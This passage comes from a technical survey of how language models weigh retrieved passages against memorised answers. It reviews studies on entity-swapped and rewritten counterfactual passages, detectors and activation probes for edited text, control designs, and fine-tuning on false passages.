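The same passage can overturn one stored answer and fail against another. To measure how firm an answer is, Li and colleagues asked each question in seven paraphrased forms without a passage, then used a language model to group the answers that agreed. If $p_i$ is the share of the seven answers that fall into group $i$, the strength of the memory is the negative entropy of these shares:

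$$S = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The score is 0 if the answers to all seven paraphrases agree, and it becomes more negative the more they differ. If six agree and one differs, it is about −0.41. Li and colleagues put questions scoring from −0.25 to 0 in their highest group, so that group contains only questions that a model answered the same way every time.

In all six models and both datasets, the share of original answers rose with memory strength, and the share of counterfactual answers fell. The evidence was a single direct sentence, so differences in coherence between passages can't have produced the trend. The trend was similar for the other styles of evidence. But memory strength did not explain the differences between models, since LLaMA3.2-3B had the weakest memory on average but gave the second-highest share of original answers.

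The frequency of a name in ordinary text gives a rougher measure of the same thing. Fouilhé and colleagues found that when one line of context contradicted the memorised capital, Pythia-12B still gave the memorised one 10.9% of the time for the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 74.5% of the time for the most-mentioned tenth. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were similar, at 11.4% and 9.3%. They suggest that a model trained on much more data may have stored even rare facts firmly.

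Neither study changed the strength of a memory experimentally, so questions with firm answers may also differ from the others in other ways, such as having more famous subjects. But the relationship is strong enough to distort a comparison of methods. If one method fails more often on well-known facts and researchers discard those failures, that method's remaining passages will look more persuasive than they are.

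### Which factors the experiments isolate

None of these experiments varies leftover facts while keeping everything else the same. The two later versions of the *Pride and Prejudice* passage illustrate such a test. Both name Dickens twice and are about the same length, but one gives him Austen's dates, home and sister, while the other gives him his own. A few hundred pairs like this, with the same question and prompt, would show whether models rely less on a passage because of facts that don't fit.

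| Factor | Effect on context reliance | Did the study hold other factors fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent passage instead of a one-line claim (Fouilhé and colleagues) | Up in all 31 models | No. Length and detail changed too, and probably repetition |
| Unrelated prose after the claim (Fouilhé and colleagues) | Up in larger Pythia models, mixed elsewhere | Mostly. The distance between claim and question also grew |
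| Bare claim instead of a passage, against a rival paragraph (Xie and colleagues) | Down sharply | No. Length, detail and repetition all fell |
| Same facts in separate pieces (Xie and colleagues) | Down | Partly. The facts stayed the same, but the arrangement changed |
| Repetition of the claim (Fouilhé and colleagues, Li and colleagues) | Up in Pythia and three of the six models of Li and colleagues | Mostly. The wording stayed the same, but the text grew |
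| Paraphrases instead of repetition (Li and colleagues) | Up, though barely in some models | Yes, for the claim and the number of sentences |
| Name of the wrong type (Longpre and colleagues) | Down, mostly for dates and numbers | No. Grammar suffered too |
| More popular replacement (Longpre and colleagues) | Up on familiar questions | Yes, for the passage and the type of name |
| Less plausible passage (Sun and colleagues) | Down when models should answer from memory, unclear otherwise | No. The passages also had different origins |
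| Editing without a conflict (Longpre and colleagues) | Not applicable, but more stray answers | Mostly. The passage stayed true, apart from faulty aliases |
| Firmer memory (Li and colleagues) | Down | Partly. The style of evidence stayed the same, but the questions differed |
| Leftover facts alone | Unknown | No experiment here isolates them |

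## Whether edited passages can be detected

Xie and colleagues suspect that models disregard passages with swapped entities because they detect the incoherence. If so, edited passages must differ recognizably from untouched ones, and models must detect the difference. Researchers have examined the first condition with classifiers that read the passage, and the second with probes of a model's activations.

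### A detector inside a question-answering system

Hong and colleagues built their detector, a discriminator, into Fusion-in-Decoder, the system that Chen and colleagues also studied. An encoder turns the question and one retrieved document at a time into a numerical representation. The discriminator, a single-layer network, uses this representation to estimate the probability that the document has been altered. Because it never receives two documents together, it can't compare them and must rely on the text of that one document or on facts stored in the encoder.

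The system learns to answer questions and to recognise edits at the same time, by minimising the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{qa} + L_{bce} + L_{contra}$$

The first penalises wrong answers. The second penalises wrong verdicts on single documents. If $p_m$ is the predicted probability that document $m$ is an edited one, and $t_m$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, then for $M$ documents

$$L_{bce} = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big[t_m \log p_m + (1 - t_m) \log (1 - p_m)\big]$$

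The third loss compares the original and altered documents for each question, so that the discriminator can't succeed by calling everything original. It made no difference to detection on average, but the system answered slightly more questions correctly with it (44.3% against 43.0%).

For the main test, the researchers took the top five documents for each of 1,830 Natural Questions items and swapped the answer for a random name of the same type in about a quarter of all the documents. The discriminator flagged 64.82% of the swapped documents (its recall) and about 1% of the untouched ones. Of the documents it flagged, 95.77% were swapped (its precision). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 77.31%.

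Hong and colleagues found names that clashed with the surrounding text in only 27.5% of the swapped documents they sampled, so the discriminator must also have flagged many documents without such a clash.

Stored answers don't seem to explain the rest. Without any documents, the Fusion-in-Decoder model answered only 14.7% of the test questions correctly, far below the share of swaps that the discriminator detected. But recognising a wrong name may be easier than producing the right one. A model that can't name the founder of Victoria's Secret might still assign a low probability to Patrick Denham. The discriminator may also have learned facts from its training documents, since these also came from Wikipedia and the same page can turn up for several questions.

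### Asking a model to find the edits

Hong and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) all five documents at once, with one worked example and a warning that some documents might contain wrong information. They asked it to list the altered documents before answering. In the same test, its precision was 32.32%, its recall 50.98% and its F1 score 39.56%. This was only slightly better than flagging half of the documents at random, which would have given a precision of 25%, a recall of 50% and an F1 score of 33%.

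GPT-3.5 had far more stored knowledge than the smaller Fusion-in-Decoder model. It answered 36.8% of the test questions without documents, and on a sample of TriviaQA it answered 64.1%, compared with 4.3% for the smaller model. The trained discriminator was still much better at detecting edited passages on both datasets, probably because it had learned in training what swapped documents look like. If detection depended mainly on checking passages against stored facts, GPT-3.5 would probably have done better, especially on TriviaQA. The comparison isn't clean, because the discriminator was trained for the task and GPT-3.5 was given only one example. GPT-3.5 is also an early model, and a stronger one might check each name against its stored knowledge.

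### Swapped and rewritten documents compared

Hong and colleagues repeated these tests on MacNoise, in which a language model rewrote the same documents that the swapping program had altered. They trained a separate discriminator on rewritten documents. In the results below, about 15% of the documents were edited, so random guessing would give a precision of about 15%.

| Questions | Edited documents | Discriminator: precision | Discriminator: recall | Discriminator: F1 | GPT-3.5: precision | GPT-3.5: recall |
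|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped | 93.6% | 61.3% | 74.1% | 20.1% | 49.1% |
| Natural Questions | Rewritten | 97.6% | 63.4% | 76.8% | 17.7% | 50.9% |
| TriviaQA | Swapped | 80.4% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 16.9% | 48.3% |
| TriviaQA | Rewritten | 94.3% | 41.7% | 57.8% | 14.9% | 51.5% |

On Natural Questions, rewritten documents were no harder for a trained detector to recognise than documents with swapped entities. With about 25% and 35% of the documents edited, the F1 scores for the two methods were within about a point of each other. This is surprising if detectors rely on mismatched names, since Hong and colleagues found none in the rewritten documents they read. The detector trained on rewritten text must use another cue, such as writing style, or both detectors must respond to the false content.

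The discriminator may well have relied on style, because the rewriting prompt asked for a different one. Every rewritten document was false and every true document kept its Wikipedia wording, so the discriminator could have done well by recognising Wikipedia's style. It can't have learned only the habits of one model, though, because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the false documents for training and GPT-4 wrote those for testing.

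The TriviaQA results suggest the same thing. Hong and colleagues trained both discriminators only on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, recall fell by about 4 points for swapped documents but by 22 for rewritten ones. The swapping program was the same for both datasets, but the rewriting prompt and OpenAI's models had changed. The discriminator for rewritten documents may therefore have learned some features specific to one prompt. Rewritten documents about trivia questions might also be harder to recognise.

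The first discriminator's successful transfer doesn't rule out shortcuts, although Hong and colleagues see it as evidence against them. A random name that fits badly into a passage about a Natural Questions item will also fit badly into a passage about a trivia question, so a discriminator that relies on the bad fit would transfer too.

GPT-3.5 was weak at detecting swapped documents and almost unable to detect rewritten ones. The difference was clearer when about 35% of the Natural Questions documents were edited. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 flagged 49% of the swapped documents and 37% of the untouched ones in one test, and 51% of the rewritten documents and 46% of the untouched ones in the other.

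### Whether detection changes the answers

The same experiments give some evidence on whether a model relies less on text it can recognise as edited. The table shows how many of 256 Natural Questions items GPT-3.5 answered correctly, with and without the instruction to find the edited documents. With no edited documents and no instruction, it answered 50.4% correctly.

| Share of documents edited | Swapped, no instruction | Rewritten, no instruction | Swapped, instruction | Rewritten, instruction |
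|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40.2% | 28.5% | 37.9% | 36.3% |
| 25% | 31.3% | 23.8% | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| 35% | 22.7% | 16.0% | 21.5% | 19.5% |

Without the instruction, rewritten documents did more damage than entity swaps at every level. The original and rewritten versions belonged to the same questions, so this is a fairly direct comparison of the two methods. The result agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that coherent text is more persuasive. It also fits their explanation, since GPT-3.5 was slightly better at recognising the swaps.

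However, the instruction nearly closed the gap by improving results on rewritten documents, which GPT-3.5 could hardly recognise. Better detection of individual documents therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement. The warning may have made the model rely more on its memory in general, or the worked example may have shown it how to weigh conflicting documents. The instruction probably had no real effect on swapped documents, since it lowered accuracy on them slightly but raised it slightly on the larger test set.

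Entity swaps and rewritten passages hurt the accuracy of Fusion-in-Decoder without a discriminator about equally. Its average accuracy across the four conditions, including the one with no edits, was 44.2% with swaps and 45.2% with rewriting. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that the system mostly copies names from its passages regardless of whether they fit.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, tested newer models on both kinds of passage before trying to change their behaviour. Llama3-8B gave the memorised answer more often for swapped items (26.6%) than for MacNoise items (19.0%), as did Gemma2-9B (26.3% and 17.1%). Llama2-7B gave it about equally often for both (22.2% and 22.4%). However, the datasets may not contain the same questions, and the Llama3-8B figure for swapped items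 varied by about 6 points with the choice of examples in the prompt.

### Confidence as a trace of editing

A model's confidence could reveal an edit even if its answer doesn't. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 was more confident on the original passage than on the swapped one in 74.2% of cases for training questions, 74.4% for development questions with familiar answers, 68.5% for NewsQA and 64.1% for development questions with unfamiliar answers. If swaps had no effect on confidence, these figures should be near 50%.

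A model's confidence in its answer is a weak way to detect swapped passages. Someone who guessed that the swapped passage was the one with the less confident answer would be right 64% to 74% of the time, but would need both versions to compare. Ordinarily there is only one passage, and a model may be unsure of its answer for many other reasons.

The selection of questions also raises the figures, because keeping only those that the model answered correctly from the original passage favours questions on which the original produced a confident answer. When the model answered "Germany" to both versions, it was more confident on the original 62% to 76% of the time. Its confidence might also have been lower on the edited version because only the original states that answer, even if the model detected nothing odd about the edit.

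Alias swaps would help to separate these explanations, but Longpre and colleagues report no confidence figures for them.

### Probing a model for signs of conflict

A classifier that reads the passage can show that an edit signal exists. It doesn't show that a language model picks the signal up while reading, which is the reason for probing the model's activations. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama3-8B each question once with a passage that supported its stored answer and once with a passage that contradicted it. For NQSwap, the first was the original passage and the second the swapped one. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two cases apart from the activations at one layer:

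$$P(\text{conflict} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-xW}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $W$ is the weights the probe learns. They took $x$ only at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. They used no question in both the training and test data, and repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds.

The probe did no better than chance in the earliest layers. Accuracy began to rise around layer 8, reached about 90% at layer 14 of 32, and then declined slightly. With Llama2-7B, the researchers found peaks at layers 13 and 14 on NQSwap, MacNoise and ConflictQA (Xie et al.). They present these results only as curves and describe them as following the same trend.

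In *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025) reran the experiment with the same model on 4,746 original passages and the swapped version of each. They reached about 80% accuracy, compared with the earlier 90%. They trained the probe with slightly different settings, which may or may not explain the gap. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing.

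However, the conflicting passages in NQSwap are also the edited ones, so a probe that detected editing would produce the same curve. Obvious defects alone probably couldn't raise its accuracy to 90%. In Setiawan's audit, 41% of the filtered swaps were awkward or incoherent, or hinted at the original answer. A probe that flagged that share of the swapped passages and no unedited ones would be right about 70% of the time. To do better, it would have to detect subtler misfits, such as leftover facts, or the conflict itself.

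The tests on MacNoise and ConflictQA rule out a probe that responds only to badly fitting names, but not one that responds to other differences between the passages. The MacNoise passages differ in style, as described above. In ConflictQA, the two passages can come from different models. If Zhao and colleagues used the version made for Llama2-7B, their probe could have distinguished Llama2-7B's writing from ChatGPT's.

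### What chance accuracy in the early layers can show

One reply to this objection is that the probe fails in the early layers, which deal mostly with individual words and short phrases. If it depended on superficial cues such as odd names or a telltale choice of words, it should already work there.

This reply is much weaker because Zhao and colleagues probed only the end of the prompt, after the passage and the question. In the first layers, the activations at that position mainly reflect the last few words of the prompt, which are the same whichever passage came before. Information from the passage reaches that position only as successive attention layers carry it forward. Even an obvious feature of the passage, such as whether it was in English or French, might not be readable there in the first layer.

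An easy test would be to train another probe at the same position for a trivial property, such as whether the passage mentions a river. If that probe also stays at chance until layer 8, the conflict probe's failure in earlier layers is not evidence about the kind of cue it uses. Researchers could also probe the activations at the changed name, where a surface cue should appear in early layers.

The reply also covers only simple cues. To recognise that Charles Dickens doesn't fit with Chawton and Cassandra, a model has to combine the name with facts about both Dickens and Jane Austen, which could well happen in the middle layers. So even if a probe's accuracy is at chance in the early layers, it could still be responding to leftover facts rather than to the question's answer.

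Zhao and colleagues trained a second kind of probe that avoids part of the problem. It uses only the conflicting passages and predicts whether the model will give the original or the counterfactual answer. Since all of these passages are edited, the presence of an edit can't separate the two groups. This probe was most accurate at about layer 16 or 17, slightly later than the conflict probe. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model first detects the conflict and then selects a source. But some swaps are clumsier than others, and if the model follows the clumsy ones less often, a probe that measured clumsiness would also help predict the answer.

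### Later probes

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these probes to other material without removing the confound. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), for instance, describes a system that uses a probe to find conflicting statements in retrieved text, then marks them so that the model gives them more weight. Its training data come from MQuAKE, a dataset for changing the facts stored in a model. The original statements are labelled as agreeing with the model's memory, and the altered ones as conflicting with it. If the probe has learned to recognise alterations, it could miss a genuine news report that contradicts an outdated memory, which is the case the system is meant to handle.

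*That's Deprecated!* (2025) trained a linear probe on conflicts about world capitals and Olympic winners, then applied it to conflicts in computer code. The probe could still detect them, most clearly in the larger models, so it is unlikely to have relied on knowledge of capitals or on the phrasing of one dataset. The test does not show whether the probe would also work on conflicts constructed differently.

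Laraspata and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on swapped passages to false answers. They gave Llama-3-8B questions, each with a correct or made-up answer written by another model. If the probes detect a clash with memory, they should react to the made-up answers, at least where the model knows the right one, but they hardly did. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that a false answer scores higher than a correct one, stayed near 0.5, the value for guessing. Accuracy was particularly low in layers 15 to 25, where the same probes had detected swapped passages well.

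This could be because the probes had learned to recognise swaps, because the model had stored no answer to many of those questions, or because a probe trained on long passages doesn't work on short answers. Laraspata and colleagues take the result as evidence that made-up answers and knowledge conflicts are different phenomena inside the model, but that conclusion requires the probes to have measured conflict.

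Conflicts in unedited text would be better evidence. About 70% of the items in Yang and colleagues' dataset are existing text, including news articles with opposing political views. They report that Llama-3.1-8B internally registers several types of conflict, each at a different depth. But the conflicts are between passages in the same prompt, so the model can find them by comparing the passages, without using its memory.

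### The four-cell control

To separate the effects of falsehood from those of editing, researchers need four sets of passages: true and unedited, true and edited, false and unedited, and false and edited. Most studies use only true unedited passages and false edited ones. The table shows three hypothetical detectors that would get the same results in such a study. The first four rows give the share of passages that each detector flags as false.

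| | Responds to editing | Responds to falsehood | Responds to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False and edited | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| True and unedited | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| True and edited | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| False and unedited | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| Accuracy on the usual two sets | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on all four sets | 50% | 90% | 65% |

The first detector does not detect whether a passage is true. On the usual two sets, it correctly classifies 90% of the false passages and 90% of the true ones, because all of the false ones are edited. On the other two sets it is wrong 90% of the time, so its accuracy across all four sets is 50%.

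The two influences can also be written as separate quantities. Let $r_{FE}$ be the share of false, edited passages that the detector flags, $r_{TU}$ the share of true, unedited ones, and so on. The effect of falsehood, $T$, is the average increase in flagging when a passage is false instead of true, with editing held constant. The effect of editing, $E$, is defined in the same way with truth held constant:

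$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{FE} - r_{TE}) + (r_{FU} - r_{TU})\big], \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{FE} - r_{FU}) + (r_{TE} - r_{TU})\big]$$

If the sets are the same size, accuracy on all four is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}T$. Accuracy on the usual two is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(T + E)$, which gives only the sum of the effects. For the third detector, $T$ is 0.3 and $E$ is 0.5, so more than half of its apparent success comes from editing.

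Researchers can train a probe on the usual two sets and test it on all four to learn what it relies on. They can also train a probe on all four sets, with labels for truth, so that detecting edits no longer helps it. This tests whether the activations contain usable information about truth. A probe trained this way could succeed even if the one trained on two sets fails. Slocum and colleagues came close to this second design when they implanted true facts alongside false ones.

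A passage creates a knowledge conflict when it contradicts the model's memory, whether or not the passage is true. This makes the most difficult set easier to fill. If a model has wrongly stored Sydney as the capital of Australia, an unedited passage that names Canberra is a conflict, and a passage edited to say Sydney is not. For a model that knows the right answer, the labels are reversed. With enough questions that the model gets right and enough that it gets wrong, the same swapping program produces both agreement and conflict. Both kinds of question should be easy to find, since ChatGPT was wrong on nearly half of PopQA. However, models tend to be wrong about obscure facts, and their wrong answers may be less firm than their right ones.

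### A control for each method

The edited passages that agree with memory should come from the same process as the conflicting ones, so the control depends on the method.

| Method | Control passage | What it doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Exact substitution | An alias swap by the same program | Leftover facts, which still fit the renamed entity |
| Alias-consistent substitution | An alias swap in every form, so that "Mark Twain" becomes "Samuel Clemens" and "Twain" becomes "Clemens" | Leftover facts, as above |
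| Coherent rewriting | The same language model rewrites the passage with the same instructions but keeps the original answer | Changes needed to make the new answer fit |
| Generation from scratch | The same language model writes a passage in support of the original answer | Invention, since the model can use real facts for this one |

If a probe flagged 85% of ordinary swaps and 80% of alias swaps, it would mostly be detecting unusual names. A low rate on alias swaps would be harder to interpret, because a probe could produce it by recognising facts left over from the original passage. In a sentence about the keys to the kingdom, such a probe would flag "Mary Quant" but not "Simon Peter", which fits the sentence.

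Swapping a name unrelated to the question could help test whether a probe detects the conflict or just the edit. In the *Pride and Prejudice* passage, replacing Chawton with another village leaves Jane Austen as the author but creates a detail that doesn't fit. A probe for conflicts about the author shouldn't flag this version. If the model has learned where Austen lived, though, the swap might create a different conflict, so obscure details would work best.

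The control for rewriting is simpler to produce. Hong and colleagues could have sent each document to GPT-4 again, with the same request for a new style and a similar length, but asked it to preserve the answer. Their discriminator would then have had to distinguish true rewritten documents from false ones. For ConflictQA, ChatGPT would have to write both passages, whichever model the researchers were testing.

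### Training on one method and testing on another

Another test is to train a probe on one kind of edited passage and apply it to another. A probe trained on entity swaps should fail on fluent rewritten passages if it has learned to recognise awkward names, but should work on both if it has learned to recognise a conflict with the model's memory.

Zhao and colleagues trained probes for Llama2-7B on NQSwap and on MacNoise, but they report each probe's results only for the dataset it was trained on, so we can't tell whether either probe works on the other dataset. Similar accuracy curves on the two datasets don't show that the probes use the same information. One probe could rely on names that don't fit the passage and the other on style. Both could still be most accurate at layer 14 because that is where information about the passage becomes readable at the end of the prompt.

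Hong and colleagues trained their discriminator on swapped documents, on rewritten ones, or on both, and tested each version of the system on both kinds. They measured how often the system answered correctly, not how well it detected edits. The version trained on both kinds handled both, and they conclude that a system needs training on each kind of edit it has to handle. If that is right, at least part of what a discriminator learns is specific to the method of editing. The results of Chen and colleagues also fit this, since their classifier did very well on partly swapped sets of passages and very badly on real disagreements.

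A probe that transfers between swapped and rewritten passages may be detecting a defect that both can share, such as facts left over from the original passage. The rewritten document about Michael Thomas Grant, for example, kept Joe Spano's date of birth and television roles, as a swapped document would. Testing the transferred probe on alias swaps and on true rewritten passages would reduce this ambiguity, and excluding rewritten passages with leftover facts would reduce it further.

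None of these studies ranks exact substitution, alias-consistent substitution and coherent rewriting by how easy they are to detect, and none reports a detection rate for alias-consistent substitution. Which of the other two is easier to detect depends on the detector. Discriminators trained on each method did about equally well on Natural Questions, while GPT-3.5, which was only prompted, detected exact substitutions slightly better than coherent rewrites.

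## What models learn when trained on swapped or consistent false text

A question-answering model trained on edited passages can learn to use an edit signal even if no one intended it to. Since 2021, researchers have added such passages to training data, usually to make models follow the text they are given.

### Adding swapped passages to the training data

Longpre and colleagues tried to train their T5 model not to rely on memorised answers. Their training set paired each Natural Questions item with one retrieved passage. If the passage contained an answer they could replace, they added a copy that replaced it with a random name of the same type and made that name the correct response. The copies amounted to 25% of the original training set.

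| Test questions | Memorization ratio before | Memorization ratio after | Accuracy on original passages before | Accuracy on original passages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| Development, familiar answers | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| Development, unfamiliar answers | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

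Accuracy, the share of answers that exactly match the reference, rose by 7.1 points on questions with unfamiliar answers and by 4.4 points on NewsQA, so the model also got better at reading unaltered text. Accuracy fell by 6 points on the training questions (the paper reports 5.0), presumably because the model recited fewer memorised answers.

Some of the improvement may have come from training on more passages that contain the answer, rather than from the false names. Every added passage contained its answer, but many of the retrieved ones did not. If retrieval was about as good as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the additions raised the share of training passages containing the answer from roughly 49% to 59%. Longpre and colleagues found that training only on passages that contain the answer nearly eliminates a model's reliance on memory. Adding the same number of true passages instead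 would show how much the false names contributed.

### What a low ratio on more swaps can show

The same program made the swapped passages for training and testing. The model may have learned to follow a passage regardless of its content, or it may have learned a narrower rule of answering with the name that doesn't fit its surroundings, since that name is usually the correct answer in a swapped training passage.

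The narrow rule would work on the exact swap of the *Pride and Prejudice* passage but fail on the coherent version, where Dickens's name doesn't stand out. A model that had learned only this rule might go back to answering "Jane Austen". The low ratios therefore show that the model follows swapped passages, but leave open whether it would follow coherent ones.

The accuracy gains on original passages are evidence that the model learned more than the narrow rule, since those passages contain no swapped names. But the original passages are true, so the gains don't show how the model would treat a coherent passage that contradicts a firmly stored answer.

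### Signs of the shortcut in DisentQA

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 models of up to 11 billion parameters on a similar mixture. They started with 85,540 Natural Questions items, each with a passage containing the answer, and added 30,653 same-type swaps. Some models also saw questions with an empty or unrelated passage, for which the correct response was "unanswerable". These are the accuracies of the largest models on 1,365 test questions:

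| Training examples | Original passages | Swapped passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.3% | 66.8% |
| Original and swapped | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Original and unanswerable | 80.8% | 69.3% |
| All of these | 78.3% | 85.0% |

The model trained on everything did nearly 7 points better on the swapped passages than on the originals, although the two differ only in the swapped name and conflict with memory should make the swapped ones harder. Aharoni and colleagues suggest the model may recognise the altered text as somewhat unnatural, which they consider a minor limitation.

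One of their examples shows how this could help. Asked who wrote Ringo Starr's song "Photograph", a model answered George Harrison, who co-wrote it with Starr, but the dataset's expected answer was Starr. In a swapped version, an out-of-place name would reveal which of the two writers was expected. Scoring may also contribute, because an original passage may contain both "Napoleon Bonaparte" and "Napoleon", and the short form can be marked wrong, while a swapped passage usually has only one form of the new name.

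Some of the models had to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. Given a passage that credited John Locke with the Pietà and the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, the model trained on all the data answered John Locke from the passage and Michelangelo from memory. The accuracy of the memory answer varied with the passage, although an answer that really came from memory should not depend on it. The memory answer was correct for 31.1% of questions with an empty passage, 30.2% with an unrelated one and 44.7% with a swapped one.

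Aharoni and colleagues think the model may have learned to use "hints" in the swapped text. The most obvious candidates are leftover facts. The model may have learned to get both answers from the same passage, by taking the new name as the first and working out the old name from the facts that remained. A coherent rewriting would remove most of those hints. If the model's "memory" answers then fell back to about 31%, that would confirm it had been relying on them.

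### Better training passages without false statements

*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of false passages from that of passages that simply contain the answer. The Google researchers wanted models to follow relevant text and otherwise rely on memory. They fine-tuned T5 and PaLM models on true passages, passages with a plausible false answer in place of the true one, and irrelevant passages. For irrelevant passages, the correct response was the answer the model had given without a passage before training.

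They also trained versions without any false passages, filtering out more and more of the TriviaQA passages that didn't support their answers. They then tested how often each version gave the counterfactual answer on questions that all the original models could answer from memory.

| Training data, with no false passages | TriviaQA passages that don't support the answer | PaLM 62B | T5 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
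| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63% | 15% | 37% |
| Passages that contain the answer's wording | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter filter | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| TriviaQA removed | 0% | 52% | 69% |

PaLM's context reliance more than tripled even though none of its training passages were false. Irrelevant passages are also treated differently in the first row than in the others, but context reliance continues to rise from the second row to the last. This supports the suspicion that part of the 2021 improvement came from better passages.

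Still, training that included false passages made the largest PaLM model 24 times as likely to follow a conflicting passage as ordinary fine-tuning did, and Li, Rawat and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the false passages. However, their test may also reward the shortcut of spotting the name that doesn't fit. In one test passage, Roger Waters rejoins his "Rolling Stones bandmates" Mason, Wright and David Gilmour, all of whom were in Pink Floyd. The trained model answers "The Rolling Stones", which it could have found by following the passage or by noticing the odd name.

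### Whether the training carries over

The most relevant test of carry-over is a study of instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that context reliance first rises during this training and then falls. With Llama2-7B on the TULU dataset, it rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The paper attributes the fall to training examples whose passages repeat facts the model has already learned. Once the model handles the other examples well, relying on memory can still reduce its errors on these. When the researchers removed the quarter of examples that were easiest to answer without the passage, context reliance barely fell.

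They then tried adding same-type swaps from Natural Questions and tested the result on two other kinds of conflict. One was a set of biographies of 500 real people, all with a similar structure so that a program could replace every name and achievement. In the other, the model is told to give a famous saying an unusual ending, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

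When the swaps made up 10% of the Alpaca dataset, context reliance improved noticeably on the biographies but not on the sayings. When they made up 1% of TULU, it hardly improved even on the biographies. The improvement on the biographies is modest carry-over from swaps that often leave old names behind to cleaner swaps. It suggests that the model had learned to do more than look for stray surnames. The sayings are less informative about coherent passages because they contain no passage.

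Goyal and colleagues also built a set of 400 questions about fictional world events, with passages written by ChatGPT. This set would have been the right test for coherent text, but their plots for the experiment with added swaps cover only the biographies and the sayings.

On Alpaca, adding the swaps reduced accuracy on SQuAD, whose passages contain the answers word for word, from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues attribute the drop to the swaps discouraging answers that agree with known facts. But a model that had learned to follow its passage should have done at least as well on SQuAD as before. The model may instead have learned a rule such as preferring a surprising name, although the short answers in the added data may also have changed how it responds.

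A comparison of released models suggests that a change seen with one kind of false text can be much smaller with another. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested three models before and after instruction tuning, presenting each false fact as a single sentence or as a longer passage with supporting details. The table shows how often the models followed the false facts.

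| Model | One sentence, before | One sentence, after | Passage, before | Passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to follow false text only when it is a short, unsupported claim. But the percentages exaggerate the difference, because the passages were so persuasive before tuning. Llama's odds of following a sentence fell about sixfold, and its odds of following a passage fell about threefold. Tuning may have made the model rely more on its memory in both cases, but usually not enough to override the passage. As in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment, the short version is a bare claim, so this does not compare swapped passages with coherent ones.

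Later training datasets build their false passages in different ways. Ju and colleagues offer exact swaps for training, and *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* adds the alias-consistent ConFiQA. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025), GPT-4o writes false passages from altered facts for reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. No published study seems to train one copy of a model on swapped passages and another on coherent ones, then test whether each copy follows passages of both kinds. Hong and colleagues did train and test across the two kinds, but they trained their system to resist false documents.

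Such an experiment would need the same questions and replacement names in both training sets, and a third copy of the model trained on unaltered passages as a baseline. If the swap-trained copy followed coherent passages no more often than the baseline, it would have learned something specific to swaps. The test items would need to be hard, because models that already follow 95% of coherent passages leave little room for improvement. Adding a competing true passage would be one way to make them harder.

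The stage of training at which a model sees false text may also matter. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that, in a synthetic setting, fine-tuning on counterfactual examples quickly made a model rely too much on context. Mixing such examples into pretraining for 20% of the links in a network of facts worked better.

### Learning the false text itself

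In most of these experiments, the model learns to answer a question about a passage that contains a false statement. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, instead trained small models from scratch to predict the false text itself. He took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and mixed true and altered text in equal parts. In the random condition, a program replaced each name with a random one of the same type. In the consistent condition, it applied one mapping to the whole corpus, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo".

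The test used 2,000 new paragraphs, each in a true and an altered version. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model finds the true version more predictable:

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\ell(t_i) < \ell(f_i)\big]$$

Here $t_i$ and $f_i$ are the true and false versions, and $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for more predictable text. The bracket equals 1 if the true version has the lower $\ell$ and 0 otherwise.

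| Model size (parameters) | Random substitution | Consistent substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 69.5% | 48.7% |
| 12 million | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| 26 million | 71.5% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 71.4% | 45.9% |

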